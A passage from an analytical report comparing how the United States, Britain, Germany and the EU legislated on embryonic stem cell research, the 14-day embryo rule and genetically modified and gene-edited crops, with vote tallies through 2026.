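In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's terms, supporters tried to place the issue in medical research, where spending usually has support in both parties, and opponents placed it in abortion politics. Anti-abortion groups judged votes on that basis. Human Life Action's *ESC Senate Support List* records the 2006 Senate roll call with the note that "no" was "a pro-life vote". Democrats wanted the contrast with Republicans, and Agres reported that they hoped the issue would become more prominent in close congressional races that autumn. In October 2006 the actor Michael J. Fox, visibly affected by Parkinson's disease, appeared in television advertisements for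 Democratic candidates, including Claire McCaskill, who narrowly won a Senate seat in Missouri.

The campaigning reflected a real disagreement about what an embryo is. Michael Sandel, a Harvard political philosopher who sat on Bush's bioethics council, imagined a fire in a fertility clinic where a rescuer can save either a five-year-old girl or a tray of twenty frozen embryos. Sandel had never met anyone who would admit to choosing the embryos, and he inferred that nobody really believes an embryo has the same moral status as a child.

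Yuval Levin, a conservative writer who had worked for the same council and later in Bush's White House, replied in The New Atlantis with another hypothetical fire. He argued that most people would save their spouse before a stranger, but that this does not entitle them to kill strangers for their organs. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the clinic fire justifies destroying embryos, but it is weaker against Sandel's narrower claim. People save a spouse out of personal attachment, and the rescuer in the clinic has no such tie to the girl.

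Many legislators considered what would otherwise happen to the embryos. Supporters said that if a clinic was going to throw them away, research at least brought some good from the loss. Some opponents of abortion accepted this argument, including Orrin Hatch, who held that human life begins in the womb, not in a laboratory dish.

### Two bills and two vetoes

Michael Castle, a Republican from Delaware, introduced the main funding bill. Under its terms, as summarized in Voteview's *109th Congress > House > Vote 203*, the government would have had to support research on embryonic stem cells regardless of when they were derived. The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment and otherwise due to be discarded, and the donors had to consent in writing and receive no payment. The rider would have stayed in force, so extracting the cells would still have required private money.

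| Vote to widen federal funding (for–against) | Republicans | Democrats and independents | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2005 | 50–180 | 188–14 | 238–194 |
| Senate, July 2006 | 19–36 | 44–1 | 63–37 |
| Senate, April 2007 | 17–32 | 46–2 | 63–34 |

The count of 50 House Republicans comes from the Los Angeles Times' *House Defies the President on Stem Cells*, which noted that they were defying their leadership. The Senate's party figures for 2006 follow from the Southeast Missourian's report that 19 Republicans voted for the bill and one Democrat, Ben Nelson of Nebraska, voted against it. The 2007 figures come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 127*.

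Democrats supported the bill almost unanimously. About 22% of voting House Republicans supported it in 2005, as did about 35% of Senate Republicans in both 2006 and 2007. By comparison, only 7% of House Republicans had opposed the total ban on cloning in 2003. The gap between the parties in the Senate was about 63 points in 2006 and 61 in 2007, so it did not widen after a veto and a bitter election.

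Bush vetoed the bill on July 19, 2006. Less than five hours later, the House voted 235–193 to override him, 51 votes short of the necessary two-thirds (Baptist Press, 2006). Democrats won both chambers that November and tried again. The House passed the Senate's new version 247–176 in June 2007 (Voteview, *110th Congress > House > Vote 437*), and Bush vetoed that too. If the three Democrats who missed the Senate vote had all voted yes, supporters there would have had 66 votes, one short of two-thirds. But the House was still far from two-thirds, so one more senator would not have changed the outcome.

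In 2006, the Senate voted 100–0 for a bill to encourage research on ways to get cells similar to embryonic stem cells without destroying embryos, and 100–0 to ban "fetal farming", the growing and aborting of fetuses for research. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, voted for both and against Castle's bill. In *Thune Statement on Stem Cell Research Votes* (Thune 2006), he said he supported expanding research on adult and cord blood cells. This position let a Republican oppose embryo research without opposing medical progress. The fetal farming ban became law, but the alternatives bill failed in the House, where the procedure used required a two-thirds vote.

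### Politicians divided before voters

Politicians almost certainly divided on this issue before the public did. In 1994, NIH's advisers already expected trouble from a Republican Congress, and the rider was in force two years before any laboratory had human embryonic stem cells. The public could hardly have held opinions about stem cells by then, but many voters had opinions about abortion and had begun to sort by party on it. Once party leaders treated stem cells as part of the abortion dispute, voters could apply views they already held.

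Voters were probably also less divided than their representatives. A survey by the Genetics and Public Policy Center, cited in 2006 by beSpacific's *House Fails to Override Presidential Veto of Stem Cell Research Bill*, found that 67% of respondents approved of embryonic stem cell research. If the respondents were half Democrats and half Republicans, 34% of the Republicans must have approved even if every Democrat did. If 85% of Democrats approved, the Republican figure would be 49%, more than double the share of House Republicans who voted for funding. The comparison is rough, because people can approve of research and still not want to pay for it, but it fits what Fiorina found on abortion.

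Many people also seem to have seen a difference between creating an embryo for science and using one that a clinic would discard. Most respondents to the May 2002 Gallup poll disapproved of cloning embryos for research, although question wording can change poll results a lot on such an unfamiliar subject.

### Obama's order and the lawsuit

Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits on March 9, 2009, seven weeks after taking office. His executive order let NIH fund research on embryonic stem cells regardless of when scientists had derived them, but it left the rider in place. NIH's guidelines that July set much the same conditions as Castle's bill, and excluded lines from cloned embryos or embryos made for research. NIH also opened a public registry of approved lines.

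Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells then sued, arguing that the new policy violated the rider and that they would face more competition for grants. In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, provisionally agreed and ordered NIH to stop the funding. He reasoned that extracting the cells and studying them were parts of a single piece of research, which destroyed embryos. If this reading had been upheld, even Bush's policy would have been unlawful.

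An appeals court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority found the rider's wording ambiguous and NIH's reading reasonable, and noted that Congress had kept renewing the same words while knowing how NIH interpreted them. The scientists lost again in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013. The rider is therefore now settled to mean that federal money may not pay for destroying an embryo but may pay for research on the resulting cells, a meaning neither camp had chosen in 1996.

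### A technical way out

By the time Obama acted, scientists had another source of similar cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team at Kyoto University took ordinary mouse cells and switched on four genes that are active in embryonic stem cells. This returned the cells to a state in which they could develop into almost any tissue. In 2007 Yamanaka's team and the Wisconsin group did the same with human cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, destroys no embryo, and they can be made from a patient's own skin.

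The technique gave politicians one reason to stop fighting, and they had others. John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, had voted for both funding bills, so he and Obama had little to argue about. After Obama's order, researchers had the money they wanted, and opponents would have needed a new law or a new president to take it away. Years also passed without the promised cures, which made it difficult to campaign on the hope that patients in wheelchairs would walk again.

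Levin, writing in about 2018, gave Bush much of the credit for reprogrammed cells. He argued that the limit on new embryonic lines pushed scientists towards alternatives, and that Bush's second-term support for those alternatives pushed them further. NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008 and expected to spend $266 million in the year Levin was writing, but it planned to spend about 50% more than that on reprogrammed cells. Levin took this as a sign that researchers themselves already considered reprogrammed cells more important.

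Levin's claim about cause is doubtful. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where American funding rules did not apply, and Bush did not direct NIH to pursue alternatives vigorously until 2007, after the mouse result. Yamanaka also found his four genes among those known to matter in embryonic stem cells, so the alternative came partly from the research it was supposed to replace. A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Moral unease about embryos helped produce the new method, since Yamanaka has said that looking at an embryo reminded him of his daughters and made him want another way. Bush's policy may also have made American laboratories quicker to adopt it.

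Levin's reading of the budget is open to question too. A threefold increase in ten years is substantial, even if supporters had expected more. Scientists may also choose reprogrammed cells because they are easy to get and carry a particular patient's genes, so their use is weak evidence that they can replace embryonic cells in other work.

Levin did not think the episode proved that moderation works, because the case for it "was accommodated by luck". A technical solution happened to appear, so Americans never had to choose between protecting embryos and pursuing cures. He suspected that they would have chosen wrongly without it. This is the most persuasive part of his essay, and a reader who supports embryo research can accept most of it. The two parties lost interest in the dispute once it became less urgent, but they never agreed about the embryo, and the disagreement remained for anyone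 who wanted to revive it.

### The pause of 2026

The first Trump administration left Obama's policy in place, and NIH approved about 20 more lines early in that term. But under the second Trump administration, on January 22, 2026, NIH ended its funding for research using fetal tissue from elective abortions. The next day it stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry and asked the public how far other methods could replace such cells.

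The existing lines remain eligible for grants. NIH (2026) counted 503 of them, more than 200 with mutations linked to disease. It justified the pause by citing a decline in applications. It said that it had last approved a line in December 2023 and that spending on embryonic stem cells had been roughly flat since 2019, while spending on reprogrammed cells kept rising. The immediate effect on laboratories was therefore probably small. But like Bush's 2001 policy, the pause allows federal money for lines approved before a certain date and none for later ones. The largest difference is that scientists now have 503 lines instead of 21.

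Some Republicans want NIH to go much further. On April 24, 2026, 23 of them sent a letter, published by Grassley (2026), asking the agency to close the registry and end all funding for embryonic stem cell research. One of the two organizers was Roger Wicker, now a senator, whose name is on the 1996 rider. The signers put NIH's spending on this research at more than $1.2 billion from 2021 to 2024, about $300 million a year. They noted that no treatment made from the cells had been approved in the United States, while other stem cells had helped millions of patients.

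That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those patients received blood or bone marrow transplants, a decades-old treatment that uses cells able to form far fewer types of tissue. The ISSCR, the international society of stem cell scientists, replied the same day that adult cells cannot do the same work and that researchers still need embryonic cells as a standard for checking reprogrammed ones. It also said treatments derived from embryonic cells had reached Phase III trials, usually the last stage before approval, for conditions including Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy. If one of these treatments succeeds, opponents will lose one of their best arguments, but they will still have their moral objection.

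Writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, Louttit (2026) made a different case in *Public Comment*. He cited the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who supported embryonic stem cell research but wrote in 2001 that he would gladly use an equally flexible cell from another source, even at extra cost, to avoid offending people who disagreed. Louttit argued that such cells now exist and that public money should go to them. He added that many Americans might refuse a treatment that came from a destroyed embryo. But Gould's offer applied only to equally flexible cells, and the ISSCR objects that the new cells are not yet a full substitute.

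The old fight does not seem to have fully returned. Fewer than a tenth of the Republicans in Congress signed the letter, and the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) described the policy debate as dormant since 2009. The article also linked the renewed interest to arguments about the legal status of embryos since the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Budget figures may not show what is happening, because NIH (2026) changed its counting method for the 2025 fiscal year, and some totals will fall without any real cut. In September 2026, NIH's *News & Announcements* still described the pause as in effect.

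The 2009 settlement has so far held for the lines that scientists already use, but not for new ones. NIH could suspend the part covering new lines with a notice because Congress had never written it into law. The bills that Bush vetoed would have required the government to fund the research. Their supporters had a sympathetic president and majorities in both chambers in 2009 and 2010, but they relied on Obama's order instead of passing such a law.

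## Embryo research laws in Britain and Germany

Unlike the United States, Britain and Germany set their rules on embryo research by statute, both in 1990. The British law lets scientists experiment on embryos under licence, while the German law makes such experiments a crime. Both countries have since had governments of the left and right, and legislators have amended the rules several times, but neither country has reversed its basic choice.

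### The Warnock committee

Britain faced the question of embryo research early because the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg in a laboratory, was born there in 1978. IVF left spare embryos, and people disagreed about what scientists should be allowed to do with them. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes two camps, one opposed to all embryo research and the other in favour of continuing it for as long as an embryo could be kept alive. The government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. Its sixteen members included scientists, doctors, legal experts, a social worker and a theologian, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*.

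In its July 1984 report, the committee declined to say when human life begins, because it thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that the committee instead asked up to what stage destroying an embryo could be justified. It settled on 14 days after fertilization. The primitive streak, a line of cells along which the body starts to form, appears at about that point. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, and nobody can tell which cells will become the fetus and which the placenta.

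Those facts don't prove that an embryo matters more on day 15 than on day 13. Warnock conceded that the exact limit of 14 days was partly arbitrary, but she wanted a rule that laboratories could follow and inspectors could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14".

### A bill with two alternative clauses

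The House of Commons almost rejected this compromise at the start. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then sitting as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill to ban embryo research. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, shows that the bill passed its first major vote on February 15, 1985, by 238 to 66, with support from Conservative, Labour, Liberal and Scottish National members. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock report's chances.

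But Powell's bill was not a government bill, so it got little debating time, which its opponents used up. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that the government was too divided to grant more. The chief whip, who manages the governing party's votes, had supported the bill, while most of the cabinet had abstained. Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative who later tried to revive the ban, complained in Hansard that a minority was thwarting the will of Parliament.

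Research meanwhile went on with no law to govern it. In 1985 two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists followed its guidelines. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told the Commons in 1990 that a researcher could legally try to clone a person.

When the government finally wrote its own bill, it included two versions of the clause on licensing. Both let a new regulator license fertility treatment and the storage of embryos, but only one also let it license research. Veitch, in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*, called this a "neat sidestep". Clarke said the government took "no collective stance", and members had a free vote, without party instructions. The House of Lords chose the version that allowed research. The Commons agreed by 362 to 189 on April 23, 1990, according to Hansard.

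This procedure avoided the kind of deadlock Congress reached over cloning, where both camps could settle for no law. The British bill would create a regulator whichever research clause won, so members who lost that vote could not easily go back to having no law.

Earlier that evening the Commons had rejected a ban on research, with Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, voting the same way as Tony Benn and Jeremy Corbyn from the left of the Labour Party. The 189 who then voted against licensed research included the future Conservative leader William Hague, the left-wing Labour member George Galloway, and two opponents in Northern Irish politics, Ian Paisley and John Hume. A count of the names suggests that about 56% of voting Conservatives and 85% of voting Labour members supported research. This gap of roughly 30 points is about half the gap between the parties in the US Senate's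 votes on stem cell funding.

The reversal since 1985 was smaller than it looks. Fewer than half of all members had voted on Powell's bill, and the number voting for a ban fell only from 238 to 189. The main change was that hundreds of members who had not voted in 1985 now voted for research. By then there had been an election, the voluntary authority had operated for five years, and infertile couples had written to their representatives.

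### One licence for each project

The 1990 Act made it an offence to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence from the new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). A research licence covers one named project, which must serve a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding infertility, miscarriage or congenital disease. No licence can allow an embryo to be kept or used after 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The HFEA's members included non-scientists, and its former chair Ruth Deech recalled in Hansard (2026) that among them were "a bishop, a rabbi and an actress".

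Parliament set the limits and permitted purposes of research, and the HFEA ruled on individual projects. Many new techniques therefore never needed a vote. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. *Emerging ethical perspectives* explains that the existing rules covered such work, and the HFEA approved her project a few months later.

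Parliament itself had to decide on larger changes. The original list of purposes did not cover using stem cells to treat disease, so ministers proposed an order to add research into serious diseases. The Commons approved it in December 2000 and the Lords in January 2001. In New Humanist's *Parliamentary column*, a leading supporter of the change complained that the well-organized anti-abortion lobby had tried to reopen questions settled in 1990. The new purposes also allowed research cloning, and later in 2001 Parliament banned reproductive cloning, the combination that Congress had been unable to pass.

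The 2008 Act updated the whole law. Human eggs were scarce, so the Act allowed scientists to make embryos that combined human and animal material, for instance by putting a human nucleus into a cow egg whose own nucleus had been removed. An attempt to ban these hybrids failed on a free vote. Gordon Brown, the Labour prime minister, and David Cameron, the Conservative leader, opposed the ban, while three Catholic members of Brown's cabinet voted for it, according to a report archived by News Sniffer.

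In 2015 the Commons approved mitochondrial donation on a free vote, on condition that the HFEA consider each patient's case separately. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. If hers is faulty, the child may become severely ill. Doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. Many countries forbid such changes to human inheritance.

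| House of Commons vote | For allowing the work | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Powell's ban on embryo research, 1985 | 66 | 238 |
| Licensed embryo research, 1990 | 362 | 189 |
| Research into serious disease, including stem cells, 2000 | 366 | 174 |
| Human-animal hybrid embryos, 2008 | 336 | 176 |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2015 | 382 | 128 |

### Germany's ban

Germany also started with an expert committee, led by Ernst Benda, a former head of the Constitutional Court. According to Banchoff's *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States* (2008), the committee's 1985 report recommended punishing anyone who created embryos for research, but would have allowed some experiments on embryos left over from IVF. The political parties found this too permissive and decided on a total ban.

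Germany's Embryo Protection Act, passed in December 1990, set a penalty of up to three years in prison for fertilizing an egg for any purpose except pregnancy, or for using an embryo for any purpose except its own survival. Majorities of the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens supported the ban. Only the small, pro-market Free Democrats favoured allowing some research. The Catholic bishops and the main Protestant church had issued a joint declaration against embryo research in 1989, their first on any policy.

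Banchoff attributes much of this agreement to memories of the Nazi period, when doctors sterilized and killed disabled people and experimented on prisoners. The first article of Germany's 1949 constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable, was partly a response to those crimes. Christian conservatives and the secular left could both use this article to argue that nobody may treat a human life merely as a means to help others.

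This was the kind of left-right coalition that Jeremy Rifkin had hoped to build in the United States, but in Germany it had a majority. The German parties also had more in common than the American allies did, because they shared a principle that supported a ban. A left-wing politician could defend that principle without appearing to side with the religious right.

### A cut-off date that moved

The 1990 law did not address whether Germans could work with embryonic stem cells that others had derived abroad. In 2001 the German Science Foundation, which funds research, received an application to do this and waited for the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to decide. Most members of a parliamentary commission opposed importing any cells. Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor, wanted a more permissive policy and had appointed a separate ethics council, most of whose members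 backed imports.

In January 2002 the Bundestag chose between banning imports of embryonic stem cells, allowing them, and a compromise. The ban had the most support at first, but the compromise won the second round by 340 to 265. Under the resulting Stem Cell Act, German scientists could import only cell lines derived before January 1, 2002, and needed approval for each project. Like Bush's cutoff, the date was meant to avoid encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos.

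Researchers soon complained, as Americans had, that the old lines were few and of poor quality. In April 2008, 346 members voted to move the date to May 2007. Chancellor Angela Merkel and her research minister, Annette Schavan, both Christian Democrats, supported the change. Maria Böhmer, from the same party, and Volker Beck of the Greens opposed it. The leading Protestant bishop accepted a single change of date, but the Catholic bishops did not.

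Böhmer's fear of a "dam break" had some basis. If legislators move the cutoff date whenever scientists run short of cells, laboratories abroad can expect a future German market for lines they derive today. Schavan answered that the date would move only once and that the Embryo Protection Act itself was "not up for debate". Only 118 members voted to ban all research on embryonic stem cells.

### Did institutions keep the parties out?

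Free votes alone do not stop members of Parliament from splitting along party lines, which complicates the attractive explanation that free votes, expert committees and case-by-case licences kept Britain calm. Queen Mary University of London's *Assisted dying* notes that most Labour members and most Conservatives usually vote on opposite sides even when they are free to choose. In one free vote on fox hunting, 99% of voting Labour members supported a ban and 94% of Conservatives opposed it. *Divisions in the Conservative Party on Conscience Issues* (Marsh, 2011) discusses a study of the 2008 embryo votes by Philip Cowley and Mark Stuart, who also concluded that such issues remain mainly party issues.

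Party leaders also decide when to allow a free vote, often for their own advantage, as Progressive Britain's *Party rules* (2008) argued. In 2008 Labour at first offered its MPs free votes on only three parts of the bill. Barrow, in *Let's have more open parliamentary votes*, thought Brown's government was protecting itself politically at least as much as it was giving in to the churches. A free vote may therefore be mainly a sign that a party is already divided, though it probably also helps keep the party divided, because a leader who lets MPs choose sends a weaker party cue. When Brown and Cameron voted the same way, anyone looking for a cue learned only that the two leaders agreed.

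Another explanation is that abortion mattered less in these countries than in the United States, though it was still an issue in Britain. A motion recorded in Hansard (1988) asked the government to legislate on embryo research and to consider a free vote on abortion law, and the 1990 Act changed the time limit for most abortions. The 2008 bill gave members another chance to restrict abortion. The most drastic proposal lost by 393 to 71, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Amendment of the law relating to abortion* (2008), but a cut in the time limit from 24 weeks to 22 lost by only 304 to 233.

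Abortion was hotly disputed in Germany, where the Constitutional Court struck down liberal abortion laws in 1975 and 1993. Yet the German left, which wanted easier access to abortion, also voted to protect embryos in the laboratory. The politics of embryo research seems to have depended on whether the parties treated it as part of the abortion dispute. American parties did, while British parties left both subjects to individual conscience and German parties connected embryo research with Nazi medicine. This is the stronger of the two rival explanations, although it is hard to separate from the role of free votes, since Britain had long used them for abortion too.

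The other rival explanation is that parliamentary systems give a minority fewer chances to block a law. This helps explain why Britain passed its 1990 bill while the US Senate deadlocked, but Powell's failure shows that a minority could block a popular British bill when the government did not intervene. According to *Policy Struggle on Reproduction*, most comparative studies find that institutions alone do not explain countries' reproductive policies. Fewer obstacles also make a law easier to repeal, so they cannot explain why the British and German laws lasted.

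Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the British institutions probably did more to maintain the agreement than to create it. They gave scientists somewhere to apply other than Parliament and a growing number of people a reason to want the system to continue. The number of IVF patients rose from about 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023 (HFEA, *House of Lords debate*, 2026).

### Pressure on the 14-day limit

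For most of its history, the 14-day limit did not restrict research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. That changed in about 2016, and scientists began asking for more time. On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended a new limit of 30 days, which would let researchers study how the organs and the beginnings of the brain and spinal cord form. Each project that went past 14 days would have its own time limit, set in its licence. The HFEA had already proposed allowing up to 28 days, also case by case (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

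Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questioned whether the old limit had ever been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggested that it might only have signalled that some things were off limits to scientists, at a time when it did not hinder their work. She also said the public had heard about the benefits of a longer limit from scientists who stood to gain from it, and recalled the exaggerated promises about stem cells. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replied in effect that the public wants research on miscarriage and congenital conditions, which requires studying the stages when those problems arise.

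Smajdor's history is a reason for caution in treating the 14-day limit as a model of a lasting restriction. The limit faced little pressure for decades, and the regulator now wants to extend it. Germany's ban is better evidence that a restriction can last, because it stopped work that scientists could already do and wanted to do. The ban also has critics, including the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, which in 2021 recommended allowing research on surplus embryos.

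The British debate has not yet split along party lines. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and independent members all said the law needed updating, and the Conservative front bench called the HFEA's proposals "measured and pragmatic". The fertility doctor Robert Winston, a Labour member, went further and said the HFEA was no longer fit for purpose. But the government said it had no time to reform the Act in the current session. Anti-abortion campaigners already oppose the 30-day proposal. *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (Ertelt, 2026) presented it as a plan for "grisly research".

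Delay matters more for embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to imitate early embryos. British embryo law does not cover them, and scientists have followed a voluntary code since 2024. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asked Parliament to define the models as distinct from embryos, ban implanting them for reproduction, and let regulators test suitable rules. The council warned against treating them as embryos, because a similar reading of the law in Australia has effectively halted research there.

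## Genetically modified crops in Europe

British and German legislators took up embryo research on the advice of expert committees, but GM crops became a political issue in Europe through protests, newspapers and supermarkets, after officials had begun approving them. Approvals stopped within about three years, and European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops. The alliance behind the halt has outlasted the American campaign against cloning by decades, but in 2026 it could not prevent a law that will exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules.

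### From approval to a near halt

In 1990, what is now the European Union (EU) began requiring official approval for each GM crop, and few voters or politicians took any interest. In 1996 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs the approval system, allowed imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had modified to tolerate its weedkiller. American exporters mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones. Shoppers could not easily avoid soya because so many processed foods contained it, and manufacturers did not yet have to say on the packet whether it was modified.

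Monsanto's GM soya arrived in Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people and was killing them, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. GM soya had nothing to do with the disease, but officials were asking people to trust their judgement of it just after they had been badly wrong about beef. The news of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997 added to the unease. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Press coverage became more hostile and campaigning increased in the same years, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise mad cow disease caused.

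The protests were mostly small. Greenpeace blocked ships carrying GM crops. Other activists tore up field trials, often secretly and at night, because they cared more about making trials expensive than about publicity. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, did so in March 1998, and other large European chains and manufacturers had followed by the spring of 1999. The companies gave up little, because a crop that tolerates weedkiller saves farmers work but gives shoppers at most a slightly lower price. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998 but changed few minds.

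Governments were turning against the crops too. In January 1997 the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member countries, and Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it. That April more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products.

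Those five countries had enough votes to block the weighted majority needed for approval. The Commission could then have decided alone, as it had with the maize, but it chose not to. It approved no new GM crop from late 1998 until May 2004.

### An alliance that could agree on one law

Greens and the anti-corporate left opposed genetically modified crops because they objected to chemical farming, seed patents and the power of a few companies. Conservative farmers and defenders of national food traditions wanted to protect regional products and a rural way of life. Some religious groups thought scientists were interfering with creation, and in 1998 the future King Charles wrote that genetic modification took people into realms that belonged to God. In Britain the right-wing Daily Mail campaigned against "Frankenstein food" alongside Greenpeace. The biotechnology industry, most scientific academies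 and usually the European Commission supported the crops.

The American opponents of cloning also had different reasons, and some of those reasons supported different laws. The European groups could work together more easily because keeping GM crops out of the fields satisfied nearly all of them, and because they had no equivalent of the abortion dispute. A French socialist could oppose GM maize alongside a conservative farmer without anyone suspecting the socialist of secretly working for the other side.

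In the first decade or so, a politician's country often predicted their position on GM crops better than their party did. Green parties opposed them almost everywhere, and their presence in several national governments by 1999 helped the campaign against GM crops. But Tony Blair's Labour government defended GM food while the Conservative opposition called for a delay in planting. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. Nicolas Sarkozy's centre-right government banned it in France in 2008, and a minister from Bavaria's conservative party banned it in Germany the next year. Hungary's right-wing government put a commitment to GM-free farming into the 2011 constitution. Spain has grown the maize under governments of both left and right.

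*The worsening divergence of biotechnology*, by Trump, Cummings and colleagues, attributes such differences to "risk culture", meaning the habits of regulators, markets and the public in judging new technologies. It argues that once people in a cautious culture consider something too risky, later evidence of safety does little to change their minds, and it gives European attitudes to GM crops as one example. This fits how long the opposition has lasted, but it explains less well how the opposition began. The United States was stricter than Europe about various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and European wariness of GM crops grew within a few years, after particular events and campaigns.

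### Laws for a divided continent

The blocking countries had demanded stricter rules, and the EU passed them. A 2001 law required companies to assess long-term and indirect effects on the environment, monitor a crop after approval and apply again after at most ten years. Two laws in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and label any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from a GM crop. Even oil in which no test can find altered DNA must carry the label. Many companies preferred strict common rules to a different ban in each country.

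However, meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on GM crops need no label. So while the halt kept GM crops out of European fields and supermarkets advertised GM-free shelves, Europe went on importing large amounts of GM soya for its livestock.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled largely in their favour in 2006. Its panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, and that six countries had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval. The ruling had little practical effect. The Commission was already approving products again, mostly for import, and governments that wanted to keep their bans generally did.

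In 2015 a new EU law let each country forbid growing an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, used this opt-out that year. It has lasted because Spain can plant the maize and Austria can refuse it without either persuading the other. But the opt-out doesn't cover imports, and countries still deadlock over those. The Commission then decides, and it usually approves the product.

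Gene editing then raised the question of what counts as a GM crop. Tools such as CRISPR can alter a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers that had helped lead the 1990s protests, went to court with other groups to have such plants treated as GM. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in July 2018, but it kept the exemption for plants that breeders had altered at random with radiation or chemicals, on the grounds that those methods had a long safety record.

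### The gene-editing law of 2026

In 2019 governments asked the Commission to study the problem, and in July 2023 it proposed a new law. Parliament and the national governments reached a deal in December 2025 and adopted it on June 17, 2026. The law covers plants made by "new genomic techniques", which here means editing a plant's own DNA or adding DNA from a plant it could breed with.

The law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, according to *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a press release reposted by Europe Sun. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like a conventional plant. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticides cannot qualify for Category 1, so the two traits that started the dispute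 in the 1990s remain under the old rules. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still require a risk assessment and authorization.

Critics think the first category is far too wide. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, noted that a category 1 plant may have up to 80 changes in maize and 120 in wheat. Companies will not have to assess its risks before sale, label it except on bags of seed, or publish a way to detect it. Countries will lose the right to ban its cultivation. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU*, complained that the law is too restrictive because it still limits organic farming's use of the techniques and does not provide for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

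According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on July 16, 2026 and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the GM rules. Three of its articles already apply (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). As of December 2026, the Commission still has to write the detailed rules on how a company proves that its plant belongs in category 1. It asked for comments on them in September.

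Farmers' organizations split over the law. Copa and Cogeca, the main farm lobby, called it a "landmark decision", as quoted in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. In *European Parliament approves the deregulation of GMO-NGT plants* (2026), the small farmers' federation European Coordination Via Campesina called it a betrayal of farmers, consumers and small seed companies. Friends of the Earth Europe also condemned it, in a statement collected in GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026).

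### How the party groups voted

In 2024, before that year's elections, the European Parliament had supported an earlier version of the law by 336 to 238. Its members sit in groups of like-minded national parties, and HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024) shows the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) in favour by 118 to 27, the liberal Renew group by 83 to 8 and the far-right Identity and Democracy group by 45 to 4. The Socialists and Democrats opposed it by 63 to 51, and no Green voted for it. That version would have required labels on the plants and banned patents on them, but the final law did neither.

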